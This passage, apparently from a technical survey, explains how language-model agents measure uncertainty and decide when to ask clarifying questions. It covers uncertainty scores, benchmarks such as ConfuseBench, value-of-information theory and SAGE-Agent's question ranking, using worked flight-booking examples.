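That classification doesn't use the entropy formula. It also includes steps where the agent handled its uncertainty well, so the percentages show how often each kind of uncertainty arises rather than how often it causes failure. One kind of uncertainty about the world that is easy to overlook is whether the task is finished, which accounts for 1,281 steps if partly completed tasks are included. In one of them, the agent booked a replacement flight without checking that the original was cancelled.

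Li and colleagues call disagreement between guesses "aleatoric" and doubt within them "epistemic". The older method of comparing several versions of a model uses the same formula but reverses the labels, because there the disagreement is between models. PROUR's "epistemic" score, like the step classification, mixes world uncertainty with model uncertainty. A low-quality guess at a date and a missing fare rule both raise the score, and PROUR responds to both with a look-up. A look-up works if a tool has the answer, but not if the model has all the facts and reasons badly about them.

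The thresholds don't carry over well from one model to another. For GLM-4-32B, the same tuning procedure gave 0.20 and 0.08, and using Qwen's thresholds instead lowered its task success by almost four percentage points. The method is also slow, since it makes 30 model calls per step. Most of the benefit seems to come early. Total uncertainty fell from 0.58 to 0.11 over the first 16 steps of a task, and limiting PROUR to 16 checks per task didn't reduce its success rate.

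### Having the model report two scores

Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the token probabilities that PROUR needs. Matsnev's method avoids both this problem and the extra calls by putting everything in the agent's instructions. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and then a score for request uncertainty, where 0 means the goal is fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. The model also writes its next action, its confidence in that action and a short explanation of each score. It scores the request before choosing an action so that the score can influence the choice.

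Matsnev tested this with five models in the simulated shop and in a simulated household, where the agent moves objects by typing commands. Half of the household tasks were incomplete too, such as "put a mug somewhere". For comparison, Matsnev used two methods in which the model reports a single confidence score. The model sees its earlier scores in one of these, called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, but not in the other, simpler method. Each combination of model, method and environment had 100 tasks.

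The table gives F1 for asking on the incomplete tasks, comparing the simpler single-score method with Matsnev's.

| Model | Shop, one score | Shop, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.639 |
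| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.722 |
| average | 0.177 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.678 |

The average F1 for the household is 73% higher than with the simpler method and 36% higher than with Uncertainty-Aware Memory. These gains are large, but the scores they improve on were low. When half of the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. Only GLM-4.7 beat that in the shop, and the household average was barely above it. The household agents were, however, right about whether to ask in 62% to 76% of tasks, compared with half for an agent that always asks.

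GPT-5.1 did especially badly in the shop, asking about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and about three-quarters of its questions were about complete ones. GPT-OSS-120B's precision and recall imply that it asked about roughly a quarter of the incomplete requests and four-fifths of the complete ones. One possible reason is that a complete request lists more details, so the agent is more likely to find that no product matches all of them and mistake this for a problem with the request.

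As with PROUR, the best threshold depends on the model. In the household, DeepSeek's F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.878 when Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. With the same change, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions, and its F1 fell from 0.638 to 0.071.

The confidence scores were too high with every method. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and the test. Matsnev suggests that a model that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. The scores still help rank tasks by likelihood of failure, but task length can make them look more predictive than they are. In the original household tasks, which had no deliberate gaps, Matsnev combined the scores from each step by taking their geometric mean. This predicted failure very well, but so did random numbers combined the same way. Failed tasks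 take more steps, and a geometric mean of many scores tends to be lower than one of a few, so the measure was mostly detecting task length.

Across five tests and the five models, task success averaged 28.6% with the simpler single-score method, 27.8% with Uncertainty-Aware Memory and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev calls this decline capability dilution and attributes it to the model having to divide a limited amount of reasoning between doing the task and assessing its own uncertainty. In some failed runs, the agent used most of its reasoning to judge whether the request was complete and gave little thought to the action. With about 2,500 runs per method, the average decline is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.1's success fell more on a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, but barely changed in the original household tasks.

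### Can models say why they are unsure?

Matsnev's agents had to notice that something was missing. In ConfuseBench, the test from *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, the model is told that there is a problem and must choose the remedy. It can search for more documents, ask the user or reason step by step, and each remedy suits one cause of uncertainty. The test has 650 cases from five collections of questions and tool-use tasks. In 250, the researchers removed documents that the model needs, and in another 250 the question is ambiguous. In the other 150, a model had everything it needed and still got the answer wrong.

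The six models chose the right remedy in 41% to 55% of cases, compared with 38% for always asking the user. Llama-3-70B came close to always asking. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous cases, but only 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. GPT-4o was better balanced, recognising 76%, 19% and 20% respectively. In one example, the user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the search has returned documents about London. The model may ask whether the user means London instead of searching again.

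These models are now old, and the cases are artificial. But the prompted version of PROUR's router also did poorly at a similar choice in 2026, and both results suggest that directly asking a model for the cause of its uncertainty is unreliable.

The researchers got better results with an indirect test. The model first writes a follow-up question. If that question only rewords the original, the model probably lacks the ability to answer and should reason further. Otherwise, the researchers give the model a made-up answer and tell it to give a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", so the answer depends on the user. For a factual question, the model tends to repeat the made-up answer because it knows of no alternative, so the agent should search. This test raised accuracy in choosing the right remedy from 49% to 61% for GPT-4o,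 the highest of the six models, and from 41% to 55% for Llama-3-70B.

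## How is the value of a question calculated?

An agent that recognises that a request leaves something open must still decide whether to ask a question and which to ask first. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, defines the value of a question as how much better the agent can expect to do if it hears the answer before acting than if it acts now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models and cites as its sources a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University.

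### Acting now or asking first

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight to London without naming an airport or a seat. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to Heathrow and 0.1 to Gatwick. It considers an aisle seat and a window seat equally likely, and treats the choice of seat as independent of the choice of airport. The wrong airport would cost the traveller about £100 in fares and lost time, while the wrong seat would be a minor annoyance, equivalent to perhaps £2.

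The utility $U(r,a)$ is a number for how good action $a$ is when $r$ is the right reading of the request. Here it is minus the cost of whatever the agent gets wrong, so a perfect booking scores 0. The agent doesn't know the right reading, so it averages the utility over its belief $b$ to get the expected utility of each action:

$$EU(a\mid b)=\sum_r b(r)\,U(r,a).$$

| Booking | Expected cost from the airport | Expected cost from the seat | Expected utility |
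|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow, aisle | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −11 |
| Heathrow, window | 10 | 1 | −11 |
| Gatwick, aisle | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 1 | −91 |
| Gatwick, window | 90 | 1 | −91 |

The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action, $V(b)=\max_a EU(a\mid b)$. Here the best action is to book Heathrow with either seat, which has an expected utility of −11.

A question $q$ can bring several replies. Each reply $y$ has a probability $p(y\mid q)$ and leads to an updated belief $b_y$, from which the agent again picks its best action. The value of the question is

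$$\text{value}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b).$$

If the agent asks about the airport, it expects to hear "Heathrow" with probability 0.9 and "Gatwick" with probability 0.1. Either way, it books the right airport and its only expected loss is £1 from the seat, so the value of the question is −1 − (−11) = 10. If it asks about the seat, the expected £10 loss from the airport remains, so the value is −10 − (−11) = 1. The airport question is worth £10 because the answer has a 10% chance of saving £100, and otherwise confirms what the agent would have done anyway.

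If the agent could learn everything relevant before acting, it would book perfectly every time. The gain from that is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

$$\text{EVPI}=\sum_r b(r)\max_a U(r,a)\;-\;V(b)=0-(-11)=11.$$

This calculation leaves out the traveller's time. Dong and colleagues subtract a cost from the value of each question. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a positive net value. If each question takes £3 worth of the traveller's time, the airport question has a net value of £7 and the seat question −£2, so the agent should ask about the airport and guess the seat.

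| Plan | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| book now | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| ask about the seat | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| ask about the airport | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| ask about both | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The agent could also ask about both choices in one message. Asking about the seat as well as the airport makes sense if it adds less than £1 to the bother.

The value of a question also depends on what happens after a mistake. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) that a user may correct the agent without being asked, so the agent can also learn by acting. If the traveller would notice the wrong airport on the confirmation and the airline would change it for £5, the expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × £5 = £0.50, so it isn't worth spending £3 to ask.

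### Why the value is never negative

Before costs, a question can't make the agent worse off on average, because the agent is free to ignore the answer. Let $a^*$ be the best action now. After any reply, the agent's new best action is at least as good as $a^*$, so

$$\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,V(b_y)\;\ge\;\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,EU(a^*\mid b_y)\;=\;EU(a^*\mid b)\;=\;V(b).$$

The first equality holds because the updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reply, average to the starting belief. In the airport example, the probability of Heathrow rises to 1 with probability 0.9 and falls to 0 with probability 0.1, so the average is still 0.9.

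This can also be shown on a graph with the probability of Heathrow, $x$, on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis, leaving out the seat. Booking Heathrow gives the straight line $-100(1-x)$ and booking Gatwick gives $-100x$. The agent takes whichever is higher, so $V$ is V-shaped, with a minimum of −50 at $x=0.5$. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) describe how to find the value of information on a graph like this. A straight line joins the points on the curve at the beliefs that the possible replies would produce, and the value is the gap between that line and the curve at the starting belief. Here the line runs along zero and the curve is at −10 when $x=0.9$, so the gap is 10. The gap is never negative because the maximum of any set of straight lines is convex, meaning that a line joining two points on it never passes below it.

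The gap is zero when the same action is best after every reply. For example, half of the travellers who want Heathrow would give the Paddington clue from earlier, as would a quarter of those who want Gatwick. If the agent asks "Are you staying near Paddington?", a yes raises the probability of Heathrow from 0.9 to 0.95 and a no lowers it to 0.86. The agent books Heathrow in both cases, so the question has no value.

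This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson. According to *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989), Good and L. J. Savage showed the result for someone who learns something for certain and updates by conditional probability, as the agent does when it crosses out readings that a reply excludes. Graves extends it to people who learn something without becoming certain of it.

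Good's theorem doesn't extend to every agent. An agent with imprecise beliefs might say only that the probability of Heathrow is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.95. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that, under plausible rules for deciding with such beliefs, free evidence is not always worth having. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem itself may be false. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your action depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when that is a way of doing so. In practice, asking must also leave everything else unchanged. If the last seat sells while the agent waits for a reply, the question has left the traveller worse off even though it was free.

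With language models, the belief update is a likely source of error. Instead of using a fixed formula, Dong and colleagues add an imagined question and reply to the conversation and have the model estimate the probabilities again. Nothing ensures that those estimates average out to the starting belief. Suppose the agent considers asking about the cabin, which has no bearing on the airport, and the model's estimate for Heathrow drifts from 0.9 to 0.8 whatever the imagined reply. The calculated value of the question then includes a false loss of 10. If the estimate drifts up to 0.97 instead, the value includes a false gain of 7.

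The agent also has to consider enough actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose several actions and keep the best one. They show that asking is never worse than acting immediately if the model proposes enough actions. If every proposed action is to book a flight to Heathrow, the reply "Gatwick" can't lead to a better booking, so the agent will conclude that asking about the airport has no value.

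### Bits and pounds

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected drop in entropy:

$$\text{gain}(q)=H(b)-\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,H(b_y).$$

An answer about the airport removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and an answer about the seat removes 1 bit. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about the seat first, even though the calculated value of asking about the airport is ten times higher.

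The measure goes back to Lindley (1956), *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which adapted it from Claude Shannon's information theory and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, statisticians use it widely, for example to choose starting beliefs and to design experiments. Other measures exist, and Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no universal agreement on what qualifies as a measure of an experiment's information.

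In a 1966 article (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*), Howard objected to using Shannon's measure for decisions because it uses only probabilities and can't capture how much an outcome matters. He noted that losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. Dong and colleagues apply this point in their experiments, where an agent earns 1 point for identifying an animal in one guessing game and 10 for diagnosing a disease in another. A question that raises the chance of being right by 0.2 is worth 0.2 points in the first game and 2 in the second, even if it removes the same number of bits of uncertainty in both.

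The two measures coincide for one particular job. Suppose that the agent doesn't book anything but only forecasts what the traveller wants, and that its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the reading that turns out to be right. Its best policy is to report its actual belief, which gives

$$V(b)=\sum_r b(r)\log_2 b(r)=-H(b).$$

Putting this into the formula for the value of a question gives exactly the information gain. Information gain is therefore the value of a question to a forecaster, but not necessarily to a booking agent, which has a different job.

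For booking, ranking questions by value and by entropy removed also gives the same order if each open choice has two options, the replies settle it completely and every mistake costs the same. The value is then the cost of a mistake times the probability of the less likely option, and entropy also rises with that probability. With more options, the rankings can disagree even when the stakes are equal. Suppose a mistake about either the airport or the departure time costs £50. The agent is evenly split between two airports, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a morning flight and 0.1 to each of four other times. The airport question removes 1 bit and is worth 0.5 × 50 = £25, while the time question removes 1.77 bits but is worth only 0.4 × 50 = £20. The time question removes more entropy because the agent's belief is spread over more options, but its value depends only on the cost of a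 mistake and how often the agent's best guess is wrong.

If the answer to one question is only a noisy version of the answer to another, the second question is at least as good on both measures for every decision, whatever the stakes. For example, the answer to "Are you staying near Paddington?" is a noisy version of the answer to "Heathrow or Gatwick?" David Blackwell had studied comparisons of this kind, and Lindley contrasts them with comparisons by information gain. They can't rank the airport and seat questions, because neither answer is a noisy version of the other.

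Information gain has the advantage that it can be calculated without estimating what a mistake costs. The £100 and £2 in the example are invented, and an agent's estimates would often be rough, but rough estimates are enough to rank the questions. Asking about the airport is worth more than asking about the seat as long as the wrong airport costs more than five times as much as the wrong seat. Exact figures matter more when the agent has to decide whether a question is worth £3.

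Another approach is to add information gain to the reward as a bonus. Active inference, a theory of behaviour that draws on neuroscience, has agents score their plans this way. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, finds that an agent that plans as if it will never learn anything new undervalues observation, and that the bonus can make up part of what it loses. An ideal planner doesn't need the bonus, because it already counts the better decisions that information makes possible. Wei also warns that the bonus can distract an agent from its task. In the London example, adding the bonus to the reward requires setting a value in pounds for each bit. Above £2 per bit, the agent would pay £3 to ask about the seat, and above about £17 per bit it would ask about the seat first.

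### Why values don't simply add up

The two questions about the London flight are worth 10 and 1, and knowing both answers is worth 11. The values can be added here because the agent's beliefs about the airport and the seat are independent, the costs are separate, and choosing one doesn't restrict the choice of the other. The values of questions don't always add, as Howard showed in 1966 with a problem about bidding for a contract.

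A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost. The cost $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, say in millions of dollars. The lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. The company wins if it bids below its rivals, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost.

With no further information, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $(2-b)/2$ and earns $b-\tfrac12$ on average when it wins. The expected profit is the product of the two, which is greatest at $b=\tfrac54$ and equals $\tfrac38\times\tfrac34=\tfrac{27}{96}$ there. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the cost, the lowest rival bid, or both.

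| What the company learns | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | |
| its own cost, $p$ | $1+p/2$ | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| the lowest rival bid | just under it, if it is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| both | just under the rival bid, if that is above $p$ | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Howard's figures are correct. With the cost known, for example, the expected profit is $\tfrac12(1-p/2)^2$, which averages $\tfrac{7}{24}=\tfrac{28}{96}$ over all possible costs.

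Knowing both facts is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 their separate values add up to. Once the company knows the lowest rival bid, learning its own cost is worth 2/96, twice as much as learning the cost alone. If the lowest rival bid is 0.7 and the company doesn't know its cost, it bids just under 0.7 and loses 0.2 if the work turns out to cost 0.9. If it knows both numbers, it avoids that loss by not bidding.

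Howard's 1966 article gives a slightly wrong explanation. It says that the company can never lose money if it knows both facts, but could if it knows only one. That is true if it knows only the rival bid. If it knows only its cost, it bids $1+p/2$, which is always above $p$, so it can't lose money. Howard's 1967 follow-up, also in Howard and Matheson's collection, correctly gives a zero probability of loss in that case.

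The example also shows that information helps on average but not every time. Suppose the company learns that its cost is 0.9 and raises its bid from 1.25 to 1.45. If the lowest rival bid is 1.40, the company loses a contract that would have earned it 0.35.

Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide, a difference of one bit of entropy. Howard explains that the company can use the rival bid to control whether it wins, while knowing its own cost gives it no such control. The figures for the clairvoyant are also upper limits. No cost study can be worth more than knowing the cost exactly, so the company shouldn't pay accountants more than 1/96 of a million dollars, or about 10,400 dollars.

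For an agent, the extra value of combining answers can be much larger than 1/96. Suppose a traveller wants to fly from either Heathrow or Gatwick on either Friday or Saturday, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right non-refundable ticket is worth £100 to the traveller, a wrong one loses £100, and not booking is worth 0. With no information, booking has an expected utility of 25 − 75 = −50, so the agent doesn't book. If it learns only the airport or only the day, booking is worth 50 − 50 = 0, which is no better than not booking. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, but the two together are worth £100. An agent that scores one question at a time, as Dong and colleagues' method does, would ask neither and not book, even if each question cost only £3. To avoid this, it would have to look two questions ahead or ask about the airport and the day in a single message.

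Answers can also overlap. If everyone with a meeting in Brighton wants Gatwick and everyone else wants Heathrow, "Where is your meeting?" and "Which airport?" are each worth £10 in the first example, but asking both is worth only £10 in total. The agent therefore has to recalculate the values after each reply.

### Perfect, partial and noisy answers

Researchers use the term EVPI (expected value of perfect information) for different quantities, which has caused some confusion. In decision analysis, each decision has a single EVPI, the gain from learning everything relevant to it. The gain from learning one unknown exactly is called the expected value of partial perfect information. Most real evidence is noisy, and its value is called the expected value of sample information, a term from statistics, where the evidence is usually a sample of data.

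| Quantity | What the agent learns about the London flight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| perfect information (EVPI) | the airport and the seat | 11 |
| partial perfect information | the airport | 10 |
| partial perfect information | the seat | 1 |
| sample information | the airport, from a reply that is wrong 5% of the time | 5 |

Suppose the reply is noisy because someone is booking for a colleague and names the wrong airport one time in twenty. The agent hears "Gatwick" with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, and Gatwick is right in only 0.095 / 0.14 = 68% of those cases. The agent still books Gatwick because it is more likely to be right. Overall, asking reduces wrong bookings from 10% to 5%, which saves £5 on average.

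If the reply is wrong one time in ten, it is worth nothing, because after hearing "Gatwick" the agent would be evenly split between the two airports and could just as well book Heathrow, as it would have done without asking. The reply still removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty on average. If the question costs £3, it is worth asking only if the colleague's memory is wrong less than 7% of the time.

A noisy answer to a question is never worth more than an exact answer, and an exact answer is never worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If EVPI is less than the burden of asking one question, the agent can therefore act without scoring any questions.

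Suri and colleagues use the term EVPI for the value of a single question. In the older terms, the reply gives partial perfect information if it settles a parameter, and less than that if it only narrows the parameter down, as "not business class" does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after an answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. They compare the two afterwards, so the choice between asking and acting is the same, but their figures aren't directly comparable with Dong and colleagues'.

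### How the term reached clarifying questions

Researchers applied the label to clarifying questions before large language models were in wide use. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, wanted a system to suggest questions to people writing posts on technical help forums. In their example, someone asks for help with a setting on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, but doesn't say which release. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of the wifi card isn't useful, because the answer wouldn't help anyone solve the problem. Asking whether the person has one exact combination of release, kernel and processor is too specific, because the answer will probably be "no", which gives little information.

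Their score for a question $q$ about a post $p$ is

$$\text{EVPI}(q\mid p)=\sum_j P(a_j\mid p,q)\;U(p+a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is a possible answer and $U(p+a_j)$ measures how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. To get the candidates, they searched for the ten posts most similar to the one in question and took the questions that people had asked there. The possible answers were the additions that the posters had made in response. One neural network predicted what an answer to each question would look like and compared this with the possible answers. Another network estimated the usefulness of each answer. Rao and Daumé trained both together on posts from three forums, using a collection of 77,097 posts, each with a question and an answer. The training treated the question that someone had really asked as useful and the other nine as useless, which they acknowledge is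 a noisy assumption.

For the test, ten people who had run Unix-type systems judged 500 posts, with two judges for each post. Each judge chose the best of the ten candidate questions and marked any others that were reasonable to ask. The two judges rarely agreed on the best question (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so Rao and Daumé accepted either judge's choice. The table gives the percentage of posts for which a method's first choice met each standard.

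| Method | Best according to either judge | Reasonable according to both | The question someone really asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| random choice | 17.5 | 26.4 | 10.0 |
| neural network, post and question only | 21.9 | 31.6 | 15.4 |
| neural network, post, question and answer | 25.2 | 34.4 | 20.5 |
| EVPI model | 27.7 | 36.1 | 21.4 |

The EVPI model came first on all three, but it led the next network by 2.5 points in the first column, or about a dozen posts. The candidate questions always included the one someone had really asked about the post, because the search for similar posts returned the post itself. When Rao and Daumé removed that question, the differences between the neural models, including those that didn't use answers, were no longer statistically significant. Some of the EVPI model's advantage may therefore have come from recognising which question belonged to the post.

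The formula also lacks two parts of the decision-theoretic definition. It has no maximum over actions, so it rewards answers that make a post look complete, whether or not they would change anyone's advice. It also doesn't subtract the value of the current post. Subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking, since the same amount would come off every question, but without it the score can't be used to decide whether any question is worth asking. An agent about to book a flight has to decide that, but Rao and Daumé's system didn't, because it was meant to offer a shortlist of questions while someone was still writing the post.

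## How does an agent rank questions over tool parameters?

Suri and colleagues' SAGE-Agent scores each clarifying question by how much the answer would improve the agent's chance of making the right tool call. SAGE stands for Structured Argument Uncertainty guided Elicitation, and an argument is the value given to a parameter. Unlike Rao and Daumé's score for forum questions, this score subtracts the value of acting now, so the agent can also use it to decide when to stop asking.

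The formulas and settings below come from the November 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract of the July 2026 proceedings version, Suri and colleagues describe the same combination of EVPI and a penalty for redundant questions.

### From a request to a scored question

A language model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then proposes candidate calls with any missing values marked as unknown. For "Book me a flight to London on Friday", it might fill in the date and leave the airport and cabin unknown. Each candidate $c$ gets a score, which is a product over the tool's parameters:

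$$w(c)=\prod_j p_j,\qquad p_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the parameter is filled in}\\ 1/|D_j| & \text{if it is open and has a finite domain } D_j\\ \epsilon & \text{if it is open and its domain is endless.}\end{cases}$$

With two airports and three cabins, the London candidate scores 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the chance of getting the call right by filling each gap at random. For parameters such as free text, Suri and colleagues set the factor $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, so the score would drop to about 0.000017 if the tool also needed a passenger's name. Multiplying the factors assumes that the parameters are independent. Suri and colleagues also treat all the tools as equally likely at the start.

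The model then writes five questions, given the request, the conversation so far, the candidate calls, the tools' documentation and a list of the uncertain parameters. It must label each question with the tool and parameters it is about, so that the agent can score the question without interpreting its wording. The agent sorts the candidate calls into groups by their values for the labelled parameters. For example, a question labelled "airport" puts the Heathrow calls in one group and the Gatwick calls in another.

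Let $\pi(c)$ be a call's score divided by the total of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1 and can serve as a belief. If question $q$ splits the calls into groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$, its value is

$$\text{EVPI}(q)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{c\in C_m}\pi(c)\;-\;\max_{c}\pi(c).$$

This is the general formula for the value of a question, applied to the match reward, which is 1 for exactly the right call and 0 otherwise. Under that reward, a call's expected utility is its probability, so acting now is worth the highest $\pi$. If the agent asks, the probability of each answer is the total probability of the group of calls that imply it. After hearing the answer, the agent divides each probability in that group by the total and picks the most probable call. Weighting by the answer's probability cancels the total, so the expected value after asking is the sum of the highest original probabilities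 in each group. This simplification holds only if each call implies a single answer, as a Gatwick call implies the answer "Gatwick".

The agent subtracts a penalty for going over old ground:

$$\text{score}(q)=\text{EVPI}(q)-\lambda\sum_{a\in A(q)}n_a,$$

where $A(q)$ is the set of parameters that the question is about and $n_a$ is how often the agent has already asked about parameter $a$. The first question about any parameter is therefore free. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, put a cost on every question.

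The agent asks the highest-scoring question unless its score is below $\alpha\max_c\pi(c)$, where $\alpha$ is the stopping factor. In that case, the agent executes the most probable call. It also does so if that call's probability reaches a set threshold or if the agent has reached its question limit.

After a reply, the agent narrows the domains, as in the earlier example of "not business class". The value chosen for one parameter can also limit the values allowed for another. In the simulated software that Suri and colleagues use for testing, domains also depend on the system's state. If the user registers a new credit card, `book_flight` accepts that card too, and a car with 30 gallons in its 50-gallon tank accepts at most 20 more. The agent then recalculates the scores and begins another round.

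If a call fails, the language model reads the error message and tries to fix the problem itself. If it can't, the agent writes a question about the error and scores it like the others.

### Two airports and three cabins

Suppose the agent knows everything about the London booking except the airport and the cabin, and leaves the optional seat to the airline. The candidate with these two unknowns represents six equally likely complete calls.

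| | Economy | Business | First | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Gatwick | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Best in column | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | |

A question about the cabin splits the calls by column. The three column maxima add up to 1/2, and subtracting the best overall probability leaves 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. A question about the airport splits the calls by row, and the same calculation gives 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. The agent therefore asks about the cabin. The answer leaves only two airports to guess between, which raises the agent's chance of booking the right ticket from 1/6 to 1/2.

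If the traveller says "economy", two calls remain, each with probability 1/2. The airport question is now worth 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the agent asks it and then books the right flight.

The same calculation works for any number of parameters. If there are $N$ equally likely calls and a parameter has $d$ possible values, a question about it creates $d$ groups, and the best call in each has a probability of $1/N$. The value is

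$$\text{EVPI}=\frac{d}{N}-\frac{1}{N}=\frac{d-1}{N}.$$

The agent therefore asks about the parameter with the largest domain first. This makes sense if the agent would otherwise guess at random, because a random guess among many values is usually wrong. But the size of a domain depends on how a programmer set up the tool, and may have little to do with what the user needs to say. Free text counts as 10,000 values, so a question about a missing passenger's name scores about 5,000 times as high as one about the cabin.

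The `book_flight` tool in the test set of Suri and colleagues shows how this ranking can go wrong. One of its required parameters is the cost of the flight, a number between 0 and 10,000. If the cost is unspecified, the question "How much is the flight?" easily outranks the ones about the airport and the cabin, although the traveller is the wrong person to ask. The agent will do better if it first uses the test set's tool for looking up fares, but nothing in the formula makes it do so.

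The rule also favours long questions, because asking about more parameters never lowers a question's value and there is no penalty for length. For example, "Which airport and cabin would you like?" puts each of the six calls in its own group and is worth 1 − 1/6 = 5/6. The instructions allow the model to cover several parameters in one question, so what the agent asks depends a lot on whether any of the five questions does so.

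### When some values are more likely than others

The EVPI formula also works with unequal probabilities. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, past trips suggest Heathrow with a probability of 0.6 and economy with a probability of 0.7. The airport question is then worth 0.42 + 0.28 − 0.42 = 0.28, and the cabin question is worth 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.06 − 0.42 = 0.18. The airport question now ranks first, whereas SAGE-Agent ranks the cabin question first because it gives every open value the same probability.

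If the parameters are independent, as Suri and colleagues assume, the value of a question that settles parameter $j$ simplifies to

$$\text{EVPI}(q_j)=\pi^*\,\frac{1-m_j}{m_j},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the probability of the best call and $m_j$ is the probability of the parameter's most likely value. The agent asks about the parameter for which its best guess is least certain, whatever a mistake would cost. In the previous section's example, with Heathrow at 0.9 and the seat evenly split, the airport question was worth ten times as much as the seat question. Under the match reward, the seat question is worth 0.45 and the airport question 0.05, since a booking with the wrong seat earns nothing, just like one to the wrong airport.

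### What the POMDP adds

Suri and colleagues describe the exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making a series of decisions without seeing the true state directly. The hidden state is the call the user wants. The agent can ask a question or execute a call, and it observes the user's replies. It earns 1 for the right call, minus penalties for repeated questions.

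SAGE-Agent compares questions as if it had to act straight after the next answer. A full solution would instead give the best action for every possible belief, taking into account the questions the agent could still ask later. The shortcut is common because exact solutions quickly become impossible to compute. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the work of planning grows exponentially with the number of states. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also start from a POMDP and look one question ahead, and they list this as a limitation of their method.

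The POMDP defines the ideal agent, so we can check the shortcut against it. The shortcut is optimal in the simplest case, where the parameters are independent, each answer settles one of them, and the agent may ask $k$ questions. Afterwards, the agent's chance of making the right call is the product of $m_j$ over the parameters it didn't ask about. The best plan is therefore to ask about the $k$ parameters with the smallest $m_j$, and SAGE-Agent picks exactly these, one at a time. The guarantee may not hold if the answer to one question changes the probabilities for another parameter, or if a reply settles only part of what the agent asked.

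### "Not business"

In their experiments, Suri and colleagues set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0.5 and the stopping factor $\alpha$ to 0.1. The table shows what the agent does after the traveller answers "not business" to the cabin question, assuming the agent needs a probability above 1/2 to execute a call without considering questions.

| Round | Calls left | Score of airport question | Score of cabin question | Minimum score to ask | What happens |
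|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.017 | agent asks about the cabin, traveller says "not business" |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 | 0.025 | agent asks about the airport, traveller says "Gatwick" |
| 3 | 2 | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | 0.05 | agent books |

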